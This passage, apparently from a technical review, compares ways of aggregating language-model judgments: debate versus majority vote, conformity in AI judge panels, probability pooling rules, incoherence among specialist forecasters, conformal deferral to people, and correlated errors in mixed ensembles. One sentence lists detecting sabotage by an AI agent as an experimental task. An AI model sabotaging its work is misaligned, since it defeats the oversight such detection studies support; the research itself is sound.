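|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% | 67.0% |
| School-level maths | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Common sense | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% | 84.3% |
| Average of all seven | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |

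Choi and colleagues explain the weak results with a mathematical model. In it, an agent gives each answer a weight and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. Whenever it hears an answer from an agent in the debate, it adds one to that answer's weight. Suppose the right answer has a weight of 6 and the wrong ones have a total weight of 4, so the agent is right 60 per cent of the time. If it hears five answers from equally accurate agents, three of them will be right on average. The expected weights are then 9 and 6, and the agent is still right 60 per cent of the time.

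A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale if that belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears from. In their experiments, the agents' average accuracy did stay roughly flat from round to round.

Debate can make the final vote less accurate by removing the agents' independence. If five independent agents are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 84 per cent of the time. If a debate makes them unanimous without changing their average accuracy, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time.

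But the model assumes that arguments don't matter. An agent gives a right answer with a clear proof the same weight as a wrong answer with a muddled one. The theorem therefore shows that counting one another's answers doesn't help on average, but leaves open whether agents can learn from one another's reasons. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, start from different assumptions and prove that debate beats a majority vote. They assume that an answer can help other agents find the right way to understand the task, and that at least one agent understands it correctly from the start.

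Their experiments suggest that these assumptions suit stronger models better. On LLMBar, which tests how well models judge whether answers follow instructions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82 per cent with debate and 78 per cent with a vote. On a set of reasoning tasks, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 74 per cent with debate and 82 per cent with a vote. When Choi and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 32-billion-parameter one, debate came within half a point of voting on school-level maths.

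Whether debate helps also seems to depend on the task. When agents make unrelated errors, as in arithmetic, a vote removes nearly all of them and debate can only make the result worse. Voting does little to correct a misconception that agents share, so debate has more room to help in those cases. The Qwen results in the table fit this explanation, but the Llama results fit it less well because voting beat every form of debate on both medicine and common sense.

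### Copies and mixed groups

Most of these debates were between copies of one model, which can learn little from one another. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) tested groups made up of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The models first answered alone, then exchanged short chat messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. They did this for four tasks: estimating the number of disks in a jar, rating papers submitted to a conference, spotting sabotage by an AI agent, and forecasting results at the 2026 football World Cup.

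In all four tasks, the answer a group agreed on was more accurate than the average of its members' first answers. In the jar task, the average squared error (on a logarithmic scale) fell from 0.195 to 0.164. Seeing one another's estimates without discussion also improved accuracy, but discussion improved it more, so the models were doing more than counting answers.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues repeated the jar and conference-paper tasks with groups of three copies of the same model. None of the three models gained from talking to copies of itself. However, the best single model was more accurate than the mixed group in three of the four tasks. The best model was Gemini for the jar and the football and Claude for the papers, so a developer could not have known in advance which one to trust.

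These results come from mixed groups making estimates or ratings, and the comparison was with an average instead of a majority vote, so they conflict with Choi and colleagues' results less than they seem to.

### Giving way to the majority

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of debate, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued before a judge for opposite answers to questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges were right 41 per cent of the time before reading the debate and 58 per cent afterwards. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though the fall was not statistically significant. The models may have had less to gain because they already knew most of the answers.

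Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss the case after reading the debate. The prompts gave some judges a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. Judges with the true belief outnumbered the others by one in some panels and were outnumbered by one in the rest, so accuracy started near 50 per cent by design. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54 per cent of the time, and judges in the majority only 5 per cent. When the judges didn't have to agree, these figures were 25 and 8 per cent.

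This conformity would do little damage if judges who were wrong gave way more often than judges who were right. In panels of seven copies, the opposite happened:

| Panel of seven | Minority judges who gave up a correct answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Discussion raised accuracy in the mixed panels from 58 to 64 per cent, while accuracy among the copies fell slightly. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the gain may not be due entirely to the different models. These figures are for the judges' individual answers, and Carro and colleagues did not test votes by mixed panels. For human judges, a discussion after the debate made no real difference.

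The number of peers whose verdicts each agent receives affects how quickly a group conforms. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) had seven agents check 448 factual claims. A formula updated each agent's verdict by combining it with those of its neighbours, giving more weight to confident agents. With GPT-4o and a formula that favoured an agent's own verdict, agents with two neighbours took about five rounds to agree, while agents connected to all the others took between three and four. Han and colleagues warn that denser networks also increase the risk that the group confidently settles on a wrong answer. Because the formula pulled agents towards their neighbours, the experiment is better evidence about the effect of network structure than about how readily models would conform without it.

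### Whether debate makes disagreement more orderly

Conformity can make a committee's verdicts consistent, because members who share one consistent judgment set cannot produce a contradiction. But it achieves this by removing the differences that justified having a committee. More orderly disagreement would preserve them.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, looked for something close to this in 1,980 runs with groups of five AI agents, using models that included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The topics came from 12 citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public discuss a policy question. In each run, the agents rated a list of considerations and ranked policies, then did both again. In two-thirds of the runs, they held a discussion between the two rounds.

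Before discussion, the average distance between two members' answers was about 6.5 in the AI groups, compared with 18.8 in the human groups. Discussion reduced the distance by 1.2 in the human groups but increased it by 0.3 to 0.4 in the AI groups. AI groups that mixed model families started at about 9.5 and followed the same pattern.

This seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that agents almost always converge. The difference is probably due to the task, since a maths problem has one right answer to converge on and a question about health care or begging does not. Agents that start with nearly the same views also can't move much closer, and Flechtner found that they mostly elaborated on different parts of a shared position.

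Flechtner also measured whether pairs of members agreed about the policies to a similar extent as they agreed about the considerations. This index resembles meta-agreement, because members can score highly while disagreeing about what to do. The index rose by 0.099 in the human assemblies, but by only 0.029 in AI groups that received detailed instructions on how to deliberate. It rose most on practical questions, such as what to do about a bridge, and fell on some ethically contested ones. In a small follow-up, Flechtner gave the agents personas based on real participants' answers. These groups were more diverse than the human ones at the start, but the index did not improve.

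Even a perfect score on this index would not guarantee consistent majority verdicts. In Condorcet's three-member cycle, any two members' rankings have a correlation of −0.5. If each pair's ratings of the considerations have the same correlation, the group gets a perfect score, but its majority preferences are still cyclic.

None of these experiments tests whether debate makes a group's verdicts on linked questions consistent. Carro and colleagues came closest when they asked judges a related question after a debate, to see whether a corrected belief carried over. The results for people were encouraging but not statistically significant, and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no gain. Each judge answered one question before the debate and a different one afterwards, so the experiment could not show whether a judge's answers were consistent with each other.

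Researchers could run the sampled-answer experiment suggested earlier twice, once before a debate and once after. They would need to count both the members who contradict themselves and the cases where consistent members produce a contradictory majority, because a debate could reduce the second number by increasing the first. If members adopt the majority answer to each question separately, as in the example of the three judges, every member ends up with the group's contradictory answers.

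## Combining probabilities instead of verdicts

A yes-or-no vote counts a barely convinced member the same as a nearly certain one. If two models put the probability that the defendant is liable at 0.55 and a third puts it at 0.05, a majority finds the defendant liable, although the average probability is only 0.38. Opinion pooling combines the members' probabilities into one assignment for the group. Statisticians worked on this long before language models existed, and *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviewed an already extensive literature.

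Linear pooling takes a weighted average. If member *i* gives event *A* the probability Pᵢ(*A*) and has the weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the group's probability is

P(*A*) = w₁P₁(*A*) + … + wₙPₙ(*A*).

Logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, multiplies instead of adding. It works on possible worlds, meaning complete descriptions of how things might be, and gives each world *ω* the probability

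P(*ω*) = c × P₁(*ω*)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(*ω*)^wₙ,

where c is the number that makes the total 1. An event's probability is then the sum over the worlds in which it happens. Every member must give every world a probability above zero, since a single zero would rule that world out for the whole group.

Suppose two equally weighted models put the probability of liability at 0.9 and 0.6. Linear pooling gives 0.75. Logarithmic pooling takes √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.73, for "liable" and √(0.1 × 0.4), or 0.2, for "not liable", then rescales them to add up to 1, which puts liability at about 0.79. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) points out that, on a yes-or-no question, logarithmic pooling is the same as averaging the models' log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

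### What separates the two rules

Applied to probabilities, the independence condition from the impossibility theorems requires the group's probability for each event to depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) presents a theorem that Aczél and Wagner published in 1980 and McConway in 1981. If there are more than two possible worlds, the only rules that satisfy independence and always preserve a unanimous opinion are the linear ones, which take a weighted average of the members' probabilities. For yes-or-no verdicts, the same two conditions often allow only dictatorships.

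If two outcomes can't both happen, the group's probability that one of them happens must equal the sum of its probabilities for each. A formula that pools each event separately must therefore give the same result whether it adds each member's two probabilities before pooling or adds the two pooled probabilities afterwards, as weighted averages do.

Linear pooling guarantees coherent probabilities only if each model keeps the same weight across all events. Suppose one model gives three exclusive outcomes the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. A developer who trusts the first model completely on the first outcome and the second model completely on the second gets 0.8 for both, which is impossible because the probabilities of exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1. This is awkward for a committee of specialists, because linear pooling can't give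 a model extra weight only where it is expert.

Logarithmic pooling violates independence. Suppose the program splits "not liable" into "there was no obligation" and "there was an obligation but the defendant kept it". One model divides its 0.1 for "not liable" into 0.08 and 0.02, and the other divides its 0.4 into 0.08 and 0.32. The pooled probability of liability rises from 0.79 to 0.82, although each model's own probability of liability is unchanged. Whoever writes the list of outcomes can therefore influence the result. McConway proved that independence is equivalent to immunity from this kind of agenda manipulation.

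In return, logarithmic pooling handles shared evidence better. Suppose both models read a new witness statement that is three times as likely if the defendant is not liable as if the defendant is. Bayes' theorem divides each model's odds on liability by three, so 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.6 becomes 0.33. The program could pool these new probabilities, or it could pool the old ones and update the result:

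| | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if updating the members' opinions on new evidence and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Genest showed in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under some technical conditions, logarithmic pooling is the only such rule. In *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, Genest, McConway and Schervish then described every rule with this property, including some whose weights vary with the members' opinions. Dietrich and List defend the requirement by arguing that, without it, someone could change the group's opinion by choosing when to disclose information.

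Both rules preserve unanimity, so if all members say 0.9, the group says 0.9. Dietrich and List argue that this is right only when the members have the same information. If each member reached 0.9 from separate evidence, the group as a whole has more evidence than any member and should be more confident. For that case they recommend multiplicative pooling. With two members who started from the same probability and then saw unrelated evidence, the formula for a yes-or-no question is

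group's odds = (member 1's odds × member 2's odds) / starting odds.

If both members moved from 0.5 to 0.9, the group should be at about 0.99. If they started at 0.8, it should be at 0.95. If they started at 0.9, neither learned anything and the group should stay there. Forty samples from a model that has read one contract file come close to having shared information. Agents that have each read a different file are closer to having separate information, so averaging their probabilities makes the group's estimate too cautious.

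### The price of averaging

If every member's probabilities are coherent, their linear pool is coherent too, because averaging preserves the addition rules that each member's probabilities satisfy. The average can still misrepresent how events are related in the members' probabilities.

Suppose two models treat the obligation (*p*) and the action (*q*) as independent. One gives each premise a probability of 0.9, and the other gives each 0.1.

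| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Model 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

If the premises were also independent in the group's probabilities, the conjunction would have a probability of 0.25. The group's figure of 0.41 instead implies that proof of the obligation would raise the probability of the action from 0.50 to 0.82. Neither model's probabilities imply this increase. One can interpret the increase as uncertainty about which model to trust, because proof of the obligation would suggest that Model 1 is more reliable. But it would be a mistake to read the 0.82 as a finding about the contract and the defendant's conduct.

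Logarithmic pooling gives 0.25 in this example, but it does not always preserve independence. Dietrich and List note that all linear, geometric and multiplicative rules sometimes destroy independence that every member agrees on, unless one member decides everything. They also doubt that a group should always preserve it. Independence matters when it reflects how the world works, but two events may be independent by accident in every member's opinion.

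*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2017) develops a premise-based alternative, which first pools probabilities for the basic events and then derives probabilities for the rest. The group still needs a view on how the premises are connected, because probabilities of 0.5 for *p* and 0.5 for *q* are compatible with any probability from 0 to 0.5 that both are true.

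Developers who average log-odds separately for each outcome can get incoherent probabilities. For the two models that gave three outcomes 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the separate averages correspond to probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 0.9. Logarithmic pooling avoids this by rescaling all three probabilities together, which gives about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.15.

### When every member gains

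The choice of rule also determines whether a pooled distribution can suit every member better than the member's own. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, study this question for hypothetical subagents inside a neural network. They treat each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes and interpret a high probability as a preference. A subagent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. A subagent gains from joining a group if its expected welfare is higher under the group's distribution than under its own.

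With only two outcomes, the members can't all gain. A member gains only if the group gives its favoured outcome a higher probability than the member does. If two members give the same outcome 0.9 and 0.6, any pooled probability lies between those values, so the first member loses. If they favour opposite outcomes, both lose.

Linear pooling can't benefit everyone however many outcomes there are. Member *i*'s gain is

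H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ),

where H measures how spread out a distribution is and KL, which is never negative, measures how far the group's distribution P is from the member's. An average of several distributions is at least as spread out as they are on average. The weighted average of the members' gains is therefore zero or less, so if one member gains, another must lose.

With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can make every member better off:

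| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Member 2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The logarithmic pool shifts probability from the outcomes the members disagree about to their shared favourite. It raises each member's expected welfare from about −0.375 to −0.359, while the linear pool lowers it to −0.417. However, Lee and colleagues construct groups for which no choice of weights benefits everyone.

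These results apply better to goals than to beliefs. A forecaster who gives Outcome A a probability of 0.90 thinks 0.90 is correct and has no reason to prefer 0.92. The theorems therefore don't show that a panel's logarithmic pool is more accurate than its members. They are more relevant to what happens inside a model, because many neural networks add up scores in their final layer and then convert the sums into probabilities, which amounts to logarithmic pooling.

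### Back to yes or no

Pooling postpones the discursive dilemma but does not remove it. Majority voting is a special case of linear pooling in which every member is certain, all weights are equal, and the group accepts any proposition with a pooled probability above one half. The three judges' pooled probabilities are two-thirds for each premise and one-third for liability. These probabilities are coherent. The contradiction appears only when the court applies the one-half cut-off, just as it appeared when the cut-off was applied to the frequencies from the hundred readings of the contract.

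A single model can have the same problem, for instance if it assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of two independent premises and 0.49 to their conjunction.

The high thresholds that List gives for votes also guarantee consistency for pooled probabilities. In the court example, this means accepting only propositions with a pooled probability above two-thirds.

A program can often avoid verdicts on the premises. Suppose wrongly sending a chatbot's reply does 19 times as much harm as wrongly blocking one. The program should then send a reply only if the pooled probability that it is both accurate and compliant exceeds 0.95. Because the program needs only that one probability, it never has to classify the reply as accurate or compliant.

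### Specialists who each answer one part

Pooling assumes that every member gives a probability for every event. But in a pipeline, each question usually goes to one specialist and the program puts the answers side by side, so the combined answers can be inconsistent. In an example from *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026), four specialists each gave the probability that a different sector (infrastructure, model labs, applications or other) would produce the largest stock-market debut by an American AI start-up in 2026. They didn't know that the four sectors covered every possibility, and their probabilities added up to 2.50 instead of 1.

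If the system treated these probabilities as fair prices for bets that each pay £1, somebody could sell it all four bets for £2.50 and pay out only £1. No specialist made a logical error, because any probability between 0 and 1 is coherent on its own.

Kotawala proves that when each question has one owner, coherent specialists guarantee a coherent whole if and only if every combination of their coherent answers is itself coherent. In practice, no logical link may cross from one specialist's questions to another's. If one agent gives the obligation a probability of 0.9 and another gives the action 0.8, the two answers cannot conflict. Incoherence becomes possible when a third agent gives a probability for liability, which must lie between 0.7 and 0.8. The theorem is close to a restatement of what coherence means, but developers can use it to find where incoherence could arise. It also identifies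 a way to avoid the problem, which is to have every specialist answer all the questions coherently and then average their answers. The average is coherent, but this method requires many more answers.

The main experiment used 469 groups of linked forecasting questions. Each question was randomly assigned to one of four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B), and repeating this four times per group produced 1,876 cases. Kotawala first made each model's answers coherent across the whole group, so any remaining incoherence came from mixing models.

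| Link between the questions | Cases with incoherent probabilities |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of several outcomes happens | 94% |
| One question is the negation of the other | 66% |
| One question asks whether either of two things happens | 43% |
| One question asks whether both of two things happen | 33% |

These rates count even tiny discrepancies. Kotawala measured their size as the straight-line distance from the system's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones. This distance was 0.75 in the start-up example, but no more than 0.004 in about half of the cases with known outcomes. Stronger models made the discrepancies smaller but not less frequent. With a panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 98 per cent of cases in the first row were incoherent, while the average distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072. For a question with four outcomes, a distance of 0.072 means that the probabilities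 add up to about 0.14 more or less than 1. Separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 alone also disagreed enough to cause incoherence, though less of it.

The proposed repair, projection, replaces the probabilities with the nearest coherent ones, much as the distance-based rules do for verdicts. In the start-up example, it subtracts 0.375 from each. If the true probabilities are coherent, the repaired numbers are always at least as close to them in total as the original ones. An individual number can become less accurate, however, because projection subtracts the same amount from the specialist who was right as from the three who were wrong.

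Kotawala compared projection with fixes that rely on language models, using questions with exactly one true outcome:

| Method | Average distance from coherence | Share of groups above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| No fix | 0.214 | 86% |
| Give specialists web search results | 0.283 | 87% |
| Tell specialists how the outcomes are linked | 0.066 | 53% |
| Ask another model to combine the answers | 0.028 | 15% |
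| Projection | 0 | 0% |

The second and third rows come from 30 groups and the others from 100. On the same 30 groups, the average without a fix was 0.260, so searching made it slightly worse. Kotawala describes all three alternatives as failures, which seems harsh for the last one, since it removed most of the incoherence. Projection also had an advantage, because the program gave it the exact links between the questions, while the models had to work them out from the text. In another test, a reasoning model that could consult specialists repeatedly before submitting its answer was coherent in all 200 trials, but it needed almost seven calls per outcome, compared with one for projection.

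Whether incoherence costs a bettor money depends on how the bettor uses the probabilities. Kotawala simulated 1,770 bets whose outcomes were known. For a bettor who divided the stake in proportion to the system's probabilities, projection improved the average logarithm of the payoff by 0.115, or roughly 12 per cent more money per bet. For bettors whose strategies already corrected incoherent probabilities, the gain was 0.006, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of these experiments assigned questions at random, so they are better evidence of how incoherence arises than of how often it occurs in working systems. When a planning model chose the specialists for 20 groups of questions, the average distance from coherence was half as large as under random assignment, but all 20 groups were still incoherent.

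### Pooled forecasts

When pooled probabilities are forecasts, researchers can compare them with what later happened. They usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better.

The mean forecast never scores worse than its members do on average. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that averaging log-odds does not guarantee this. If two models forecast 0.99 and 0.50 and the event doesn't happen, their average score is 0.62. The mean forecast, 0.745, scores 0.56, but the log-odds average, 0.91, scores 0.83. The paper still favours log-odds averaging on one benchmark because it worked better there, but found no consistent advantage elsewhere.

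The choice among simple averages often matters little. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that, with ten forecasts per question, the mean, the median, and a mean that drops the highest and lowest forecasts performed about equally well, and all three did much better than one forecast picked at random. A supervising agent that investigated disagreements among the forecasts did substantially better than the mean.

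Learning how much weight to give each model helps more when the models are different. Douven asked 15 models for probabilities on 254 questions from a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events. A logistic regression, which learns one weight per model, beat every individual model and all the simple averages. A neural network did about as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from the weights.

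Douven also shows that such comparisons can easily mislead, because a model may have read the answer in its training data if the event happened before its training ended. On the full set of questions, the leading models appeared 35.8 per cent better than the small ones. On the 94 questions settled after every model's training had ended, the gap was 8.9 per cent. Weights learned from older questions may therefore favour models that remember answers over models that judge well. Douven's learned weights still did well on the later questions, though 94 questions is a small test.

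Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* whether two weaker forecasters can replace a stronger one. They sorted 70 forecasters (combinations of a model, a prompt and the information supplied) into 16 comparison groups, some of them overlapping, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. With learned linear weights, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the best forecaster in 11 groups and came within 5 per cent of its score in all 16. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, so the result shows that good pairs exist, but a developer still has to find one. Adding more models did not reliably help.

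Forecasters sometimes extremise the pooled probability, meaning they push it further from one half, usually by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor *γ* greater than 1. With forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6, a factor of 1 gives the logarithmic pool of 0.79, and a factor of 1.5 gives 0.88. A factor of 2 gives 0.93, the same result as multiplicative pooling with a starting probability of one half.

Extremising has improved scores in human forecasting tournaments, but the right factor depends on the forecasters. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) works this out for two sources. If both repeat the same evidence, the factor should be 1. If they have separate evidence but exaggerate their log-odds *k*-fold, it should be 2/*k*, which is again 1 when *k* is 2. Language models trained on similar text probably share much of their evidence, and some are overconfident. Both are reasons to choose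 the factor from the models' past results instead of copying one that worked for people.

### Acting on a pooled probability

A committee can also use its pooled probabilities to decide when to leave a question to a person. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) call their version of this Conformal Social Choice in *From Debate to Decision*. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B) answered multiple-choice questions over four rounds, reading summaries of one another's answers and giving a probability for every option. A program then took the unweighted average of the models' probabilities.

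The program used a separate set of questions with known answers to set a cut-off that the correct option's pooled probability had reached about 95 per cent of the time. On a new question, it kept every option that reached the cut-off. If one option remained, the program gave that answer. If several remained, it passed the shortlist to a person, and if none did, it flagged the question for a full review.

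The cut-off adapts to how well the models perform in a subject. In mathematics, an option needed a final probability of at least 0.26 to be kept, and on average about one of the ten options remained. In law, the cut-off was only 0.003, because the models often assigned the correct answer a probability near zero. About seven options remained on average, and the system answered only 6 per cent of law questions by itself.

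If the new questions resemble the old ones, the correct answer is among the surviving options at least 95 per cent of the time. This holds even if the models' probabilities are inaccurate. But the guarantee holds only on average over all questions, and for a round chosen in advance. It doesn't cover a system that stops as soon as one option is left, and it doesn't mean that 95 per cent of the answers the system gives by itself are right.

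All three models ended up agreeing on a wrong answer to 586 of the 4,158 test questions. The method kept more than one option for 82 per cent of these, so a person would have reviewed those questions. It also did so for 32 per cent of the questions that all three models ended up answering correctly. A person would therefore have reviewed about 1,100 correct answers along with 480 wrong ones.

A much simpler rule, sending an answer to a person whenever the top pooled probability was below 0.95, did nearly as well. It caught about 15 fewer wrong answers and sent about 175 fewer correct ones for review. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the advantages of their method are the guarantee and the shortlist.

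Neither rule can detect a mistake that all the models make confidently. In mathematics, where the models were most accurate, they agreed on a wrong answer 35 times, and the conformal method flagged only four of these errors.

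## Diversity, correlated errors and mixed ensembles

A panel cannot correct a mistake that all its members make. Developers therefore often combine models from different companies, hoping the models will make different mistakes. When a program averages the members' forecasts, a short equation shows exactly how much their disagreement reduces the error.

### The value of disagreement

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, proved that

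squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average.

Suppose three models give an event probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the event happens:

| | Forecast | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.600 | 0.160 | 0.028 |
| Model 2 | 0.800 | 0.040 | 0.001 |
| Model 3 | 0.900 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| Average | 0.767 | 0.070 | 0.016 |

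The average forecast misses by 0.233, so its squared error is 0.054, which equals 0.070 − 0.016. The equation holds because each model's error is the error of the average forecast plus that model's distance from the average. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which cancels when summed over the models because their distances from the average add up to zero.

Krogh and Vedelsby call the last term the ambiguity. It cannot be negative, so the average forecast never scores worse than its members do on average. The average forecast can still be much worse than the best member, and here Model 3 alone has a squared error of only 0.010.

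A developer can calculate the ambiguity before knowing the outcome. It can never exceed the average squared error, so wide disagreement proves that some members are badly wrong, but members that agree closely may still all be wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby used the ambiguity to choose training examples for an ensemble of five small networks. At each step they tried 800 random inputs, found the one on which the networks disagreed most, and gave the networks the correct answer for it. The networks learned better this way than from examples picked at random.

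More disagreement doesn't always help. If the three forecasts were 0.4, 0.9 and 1.0, the ambiguity would rise from 0.016 to 0.069, but the average squared error would rise by the same amount, from 0.070 to 0.123. The average forecast would still be 0.767 and its squared error 0.054. Krogh and Vedelsby therefore recommend more disagreement only if it doesn't increase the members' errors.

In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) found similar equations for other measures of error, provided that the method of combining forecasts suits the measure. For the logarithmic score, the matching method is logarithmic pooling. They also compared groups of small networks with groups of larger ones at recognising handwritten digits. The small networks disagreed more, but the larger ones did better as a group because each was more accurate.

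Majority voting has no equation of this kind. Suppose three judges split two to one in favour of "liable". If the defendant is liable, majority voting lowers the error rate from the judges' average of one-third to zero. If the defendant is not liable, it raises the error rate from two-thirds to one. Wood and colleagues prove that the effect of disagreement must depend on the correct answer under any rule for combining votes, if answers count only as right or wrong. A developer therefore can't tell how much disagreement helps a voting panel without knowing the right answers to some questions.

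### Effective votes

Correlation between members' errors gives a rough idea of how much a panel adds. Suppose a panel has *n* members whose errors vary equally, and every pair of members has the same correlation *ρ*. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n* times that of a single member. With independent members it would be 1/*n*, so the panel reduces random variation as much as

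*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent members would. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 count as 9/4.52, or about two. Since the formula can never exceed 1/*ρ*, even a thousand such judges would count as fewer than 2.3.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula from survey statistics to nine models from seven developers. Two of the tests asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. AlphaNLI asked which of two hypotheses was more plausible, and RewardBench asked which of two answers was better. Kohli also estimated how accurate the majority would have been if the models had made the same kinds of mistakes independently.

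| Test | Average correlation | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The judges were also sometimes unanimously wrong, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, and 29 of those answers (about 9 per cent) were wrong.

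Using models from different developers did little to reduce the correlation. Errors were only slightly more correlated in pairs from the same developer than in other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without Gemini, the panel was 1.3 percentage points more accurate. Asking the judges to reason before answering increased the average correlation on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46, which fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike.

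Part of the correlation comes from the questions. Kohli treated the most common answer among 100 people as correct on the first three tests, and deliberately included questions on which people disagreed. If nine models share a defensible minority reading of a sentence, they are all marked wrong. But the judges still counted as only 2.7 votes on MNLI questions where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, so this can't explain all of the correlation.

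The number of effective votes also doesn't directly determine accuracy. It describes the variance of an average, and two panels with the same average correlation can have different majority error rates if their mistakes cluster differently. A developer also might not know which judge to use alone, since Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate on SNLI.

### Fifteen models and Colombian law

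A test with newer models gave a similar result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5 per cent right, and a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

The vote did much better than the average model, which got about 75 per cent right, but worse than the best four. Shared mistakes lowered its accuracy considerably. If the 15 models had erred independently, their majority would have been correct about 98 per cent of the time, even with two of them scoring below 60 per cent.

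At least one model gave the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time. Manrique and colleagues therefore seem too generous in concluding that the group "knows" the answer and voting fails to recover it. The right answer was almost always among those given, but that doesn't show that a better method could have identified it.

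### When bad cases fool everyone

A panel that votes to approve or reject can approve something bad or reject something good, and its members may share one kind of mistake more than the other. Suppose five models check a chatbot's replies. Each approves a good reply 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. One bad reply in five has a flaw that none of them can detect, so they all approve it. Each model approves any other bad reply 10 per cent of the time, again independently, which means it approves 28 per cent of bad replies overall.

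| Approvals required | Good replies blocked | Bad replies sent, assuming independence | Bad replies really sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 14% | 21% |
| 4 of 5 | 26% | 2% | 20% |

In this example, requiring a fourth approval stops almost no bad replies and blocks four times as many good ones. A developer who knows each model's error rates but assumes the errors are independent will expect it to stop most bad replies. Exactly four approvals are also much better evidence that a reply is good than five, because nearly all bad replies with at least four approvals have the hidden flaw and therefore get all five.

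Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied this problem with a model in which each member's judgment of a case combines a component that all members share with a component of its own. The latent correlation *ρ* measures how much is shared, and it can differ between good and bad cases. If each member is right with probability *p*, above one half, the error rate of a majority approaches

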